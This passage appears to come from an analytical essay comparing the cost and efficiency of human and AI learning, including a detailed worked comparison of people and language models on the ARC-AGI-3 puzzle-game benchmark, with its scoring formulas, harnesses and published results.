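| Twenty driving lessons | $1,200 | What does one more skill cost someone who already has an education? |
| An hour's wage | $30 | What does it cost to have a skilled person do the work? |

Raising and schooling a child corresponds to training a model from scratch. If the family's costs exclude school, the two together cost 495,000 dollars. Grok 4's final run cost about 1,000 times as much, DeepSeek-V3's 11 times and Olmo 3's between five and six times. The full cost of Grok 4 would be 6,000 to 20,000 times as much, but that figure includes research, while the human figure leaves out evolution.

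Grok 4's ratio is far smaller in dollars than in energy, where it is 18,000, because most of the cost of raising a child is housing, care and teaching. Parents would pay for much of this whatever the child learned, so $495,000 is a high estimate of what learning costs, but it leaves out the unpaid hours parents spend on care and teaching.

The price of a course should be compared with the cost of teaching one more skill to a pretrained model. The course's cost should include what the learner could have earned while studying. Those lost earnings may be only 300 dollars for a teenager taking 20 hours of lessons, but for an adult who gives up a job to take a degree, they can exceed the fees.

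A wage should be compared with the price of a model's answers, because both are prices for work. A reply that takes a person five minutes costs $2.50 at $30 an hour, while a 300-token reply from a model costs 0.3 cents at $10 per million tokens. Adding the cost of schooling to the wage would count some of that cost twice, since skilled workers earn more partly because they have paid for their training.

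### Why money is the least stable unit

Ratios in dollars change faster than any of the others. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for the same level of performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that, across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, which is 13-fold a year or about 160-fold over two years. The two estimates needn't conflict, because the first is a minimum and Epoch AI also finds that prices fell at very different speeds for different tasks.

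These are prices for using a model. The cost of training one to a fixed level of performance is also falling, by about fourfold a year if, as Epoch AI assumes, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Only the improvement in algorithms means that machines learn more efficiently, and the rest of the saving comes from cheaper hardware.

Meanwhile, companies are spending more and more on training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold reported on the same page. The same facts can therefore support a claim that training is becoming much cheaper, for a fixed level of skill, or much more expensive, at the frontier.

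A price also differs from the cost of the resources behind it. If a company charges one dollar for answers that cost it 20 cents to produce, a comparison based on the price makes the model look five times as expensive to run as it is. Investors' money can have the opposite effect by covering costs that customers don't pay. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic expected about 9.7 billion dollars of expenses in 2025 and 4.5 billion of revenue, so revenue would cover less than half of its spending. A company may also earn a margin on every answer while investors pay for training the next model. Taxes similarly cover schooling, so a family may pay nothing for a year of public school that costs 15,000 dollars to provide.

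A dollar figure needs a date and a statement of whether it is a price or a cost. The hours, FLOP and kilowatt-hours behind it stay the same when prices change, so publishing them too lets others recalculate the figure at new prices.

### When wasteful training pays

Patel's argument that inefficient training can be profitable depends on how often people will use the skill. Patel imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age with most of the code still unread, and even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time. A model can read the code quickly by using many chips, and then work in billions of sessions.

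With invented numbers, suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours writing examples of a task at 100 dollars an hour, and the extra training costs another million dollars. Teaching the model costs 4 million in total. A person learns the same task in 20 hours, at a cost of 1,200 dollars. Afterwards the person charges 30 dollars each time and the model costs one dollar. The model becomes cheaper after

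$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}200}{30 - 1} \approx 138{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

If offices around the world need the task a million times a day, the model breaks even with the person in about three and a half hours. If the task comes up 500 times a year, breaking even takes 276 years, so the person is the better investment even though the model is 30 times cheaper per task.

Human learning efficiency therefore has the most economic value in rare tasks. Patel thinks that many jobs regularly involve such tasks, with problems too far from the training data for anyone to prepare a model in advance. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, and in June 2026 offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes a narrower view, arguing that people keep an advantage only in work that both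 costs more to automate than it would save in wages and changes faster than developers can retrain a model or the model can adapt from its input. In the example, a model that could do the task after reading a two-page instruction would need no experts or extra training, and would be cheaper than the person from the first task.

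## A worked comparison: people and AI models learning new puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a new task without experts or extra training. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 puzzle games in March 2026 to apply its co-founder François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. People and models play the same games for the first time, without instructions, and ARC Prize counts their moves. It also publishes what it paid the people and what the model runs cost, so we can compare people and models by both moves and money.

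### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

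Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic interaction, while later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted lucky wins on first levels. The odds of winning one of those first levels by random play are 1 in 355.

The designers also tried to remove the visual cues that helped players in Dubey and colleagues' study. The games rely only on Core Knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects, and green doesn't mean "go".

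ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The 110 unpublished games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

### What the human testers did

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Other ARC Prize documents give 458 participants or "approximately 500". The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and tried about nine games each. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

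ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. This means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished all its levels, which is a much weaker claim than saying a typical person can finish every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried another did. Across all 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

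### From moves to a score

An action is any input that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the AI took. The paper's formula for the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, when finishing the level would earn only 4%.

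The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the AI completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21. The first term stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

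The formula's written description caps a level score at 115%, but the formula itself squares 1.15 and so allows 132%. An AI that reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the last would score 100% by the formula and 89% by the description. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as beating every level at or above the human baseline's efficiency, but under either version an AI can score 100% despite being less efficient than the baseline on a level.

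The baseline has changed too. The first version used the second-best player on each level and capped level scores at 100%. ARC Prize then moved to the median player and the higher cap, because one unlucky early choice could ruin a score under the stricter baseline. The April version of the paper and ARC Prize's scoring rules specify the "upper median", which is the middle player when those who completed the level are ranked by number of actions, or whichever of the middle two took more actions. ARC Prize's later report on GPT-6 Astra calls it the median among players who completed the level.

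Where only two or three people completed a level, the upper median is still the second-best player, so the change made no difference on the levels people found hardest. All of these baselines exclude people who gave up, so "human-level" on this test means as efficient as a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester, including those who got stuck, scored 48% on the public games.

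The forum user momom2 complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores, penalizes performance below the human level and hides performance above it. The last point is certainly right, because the formula gives an AI that needs 13% fewer actions than the baseline the same score as one that needs 90% fewer.

The score also can't be converted into a ratio of the resources people and models use. A model could score 7.8% by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people, or by playing the first level or two of each game as efficiently as people and then getting stuck. With data counted in actions, $R_{\text{data}}$ is 3.6 in the first case and has no finite value in the second.

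### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The table shows scores on the unpublished games. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the model company's tools to keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

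| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's change to the baseline and cap raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, so it can't explain the trend.

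The second column exists because of an experiment at OpenAI in July. Researchers there noticed that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of that record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 fit within that limit, fewer than the roughly 50 moves needed for the sixth level of one public game. When the researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens.

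Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair, as long as they weren't developed for the test, all customers can use them, and testers report them along with the cost. They also make the comparison with people fairer, because a person doesn't forget a plan after each key press.

The settings can't take all the credit for Astra's result, despite the title of Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, and on the easier public games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort. The jump to nearly 100% took both a better model and a better memory. (Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, so some details of the September results may have changed.)

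Giving a model a strategy is more problematic than giving it a memory. In pre-launch tests, researchers from Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the skill in the first case came from the researchers, and the action count doesn't include their learning.

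### One set of games, five resources

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives enough detail to compare at least two resources. The table uses Astra at maximum reasoning effort with the provider adapter. This configuration scored 98.6% on the 55 semi-private games and cost $17,332.

| Resource | Person | GPT-6 Astra | Machine divided by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: actions per level, baseline = 100 | 100 | about 48 | 0.48 |
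| Money: per game attempted | $12.78 | $315 | 25 |
| Energy: per game attempted | 3.3 Wh (brain) | not reported | probably thousands |
| Time: per game attempted | 7.4 minutes | not reported | unknown |
| Compute: per game attempted | 4 × 10^17 FLOP, at 10^15 FLOP/s | not reported | unknown |

Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to use actions less efficiently than people even after it could finish the games, because it thought a model would need to explore far more. It now finds that leading models usually play within the human range of efficiency once they have worked out a game's rules.

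The money ratio is much less stable. Astra's runs on the 55 games cost between $17,332 and $49,791 depending on the settings, or $315 to $905 per game. People received $115 per session of about nine games, which gives $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. But people often fail and Astra rarely does, so it is fairer to compare the cost of a finished game. If people finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, a finished game costs

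$$\frac{\$12.78}{0.42} + \$5 \approx \$35$$

and Astra's ratio falls from 25 to 9. The semi-private games are harder, so people probably finish fewer of them. If only two in ten attempts succeeded, a finished game would cost $69, and the ratio would be about 4.6.

The cost given for the person may also be too high, since $115 for 90 minutes is $77 an hour. At the $30 hourly wage used earlier, an attempt costs $5, which makes Astra 63 times as expensive per attempt. The person is cheaper in all these versions, but how much cheaper depends on who gets paid, how much they get paid, and whether failures count.

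Purpose-built programs already cost close to what people cost on the easier games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists one from July that scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game. That program writes a second program that imitates the game, then uses it to plan moves. However, anyone can study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

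ARC Prize prices the brain's 20 watts as electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 0.6 cents per session and 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $315 is about 470,000 times the per-game figure, but this compares the cost of the person's energy with Astra's full price, which also covers chips, staff and profit. If electricity made up 5% of Astra's price (an invented share), the ratio would be about 24,000. For Astra to match the brain, electricity would have to be less than a four-hundred-thousandth of its price. The person therefore almost certainly uses less energy, although nobody has published a measurement.

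The time comparison also lacks a machine figure, because ARC Prize doesn't report how many hours the runs took. It does report that runs with the provider adapter were about 3.66 times faster than standard runs and used 49% fewer tokens, over the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved.

Combining figures from different rows of the table could be misleading, because ARC Prize reports the cost for the semi-private games but doesn't specify which games the 51.7% covers.

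### What the action count leaves out

People had little reason to save moves, because the bonus depended on finishing and trying a key takes a fraction of a second. Some testers replayed a level to solve it more efficiently, but a player who wanted to earn the most in 90 minutes would experiment freely. OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them either, but they reason at length before each move. Astra's lead in actions may therefore partly reflect different playing strategies. Researchers could measure this effect by paying a new group of people for every move they saved.

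Reasoning and moves can also replace each other. With the provider adapter, Astra's cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 with reasoning turned off to $17,332 at maximum effort, presumably because more reasoning per move meant fewer moves and less text to process overall. A count of real actions leaves out the practice done through reasoning, just as it leaves out the imagined games of EfficientZero V2.

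The gap between real and imagined practice grows when a model can run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it do so. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Such programs can try thousands of moves without using any actions in the game. ARC Prize warns that these results aren't comparable with the human tests, because the people couldn't run code and didn't even have a notepad.

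The comparison's largest omission is everything the players learned before their first move. The ratio of 0.48 is marginal in the sense of $S_r(C \mid B)$, where the base $B$ is an adult's life for the people and prior training for Astra. It doesn't reduce the gap in total language exposure, where a leading model trains on tens of thousands of times more language than a person encounters.

The comparison does bear on Patel's claim that models remain inefficient even when learning one more skill. If Astra had never practised on anything similar, it learned these games from less experience than people needed, and without hundreds of experts. But OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games, and the action count would not include that practice. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two previous tests, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the tests' numbering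 of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the numbering or the test to it.

ARC Prize made the unpublished games unlike the public ones to prevent this, and Astra still did well on them. That is good evidence of broad skill at learning small games, but it doesn't prove that Astra acquired that skill efficiently. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are far simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and clear goals. Patel's examples are jobs such as software engineering, where the rules may change and the goals may be unclear.

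### Whether in-context learning is learning

Astra's parameters don't change while it plays. Everything it finds out about a game is in its input, often in its own shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. Some people would call this reasoning and reserve "learning" for changes to the parameters.

Astra is learning by the definition used here, because it starts without knowing the rules, gains experience and then reaches a level of skill it didn't have before. At maximum effort, it scores 98.6% in the harness that keeps its earlier reasoning and 62.7% in the one that keeps only its notes, with the same parameters and games. If Astra simply recognised each game from training, losing its earlier reasoning should matter much less.

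How much experience machines need seems to depend on how they learn. In a trial competition in 2025, the winning entry was a small network that learned by reinforcement which moves would change the picture. It scored 12.58% by exploring as much as possible. In *Reason to Play*, a 2026 study, reasoning models needed about as many steps as people, while reinforcement-learning agents needed 10 to 100 times more. *Learn2Play Bench*, also from 2026, examines how people and agents use their experience.

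But a person who plays a game again next week will remember some of it, whereas a model starts afresh unless someone has saved its notes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this difference because everyone plays each game only once. Suppose a person needs 100 actions the first time and 40 each time after that, and a model needs 48 every time. The model's total number of actions is lower than the person's through the seventh play and higher after that.

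The figure of 40 is invented, but measuring the real one would be easy. Researchers could bring the testers back after a week and run the model again, once with its old notes and once without. The notes are text, so if they help, a developer can give them to every copy of the model, whereas the testers would have to explain the game to each new player.
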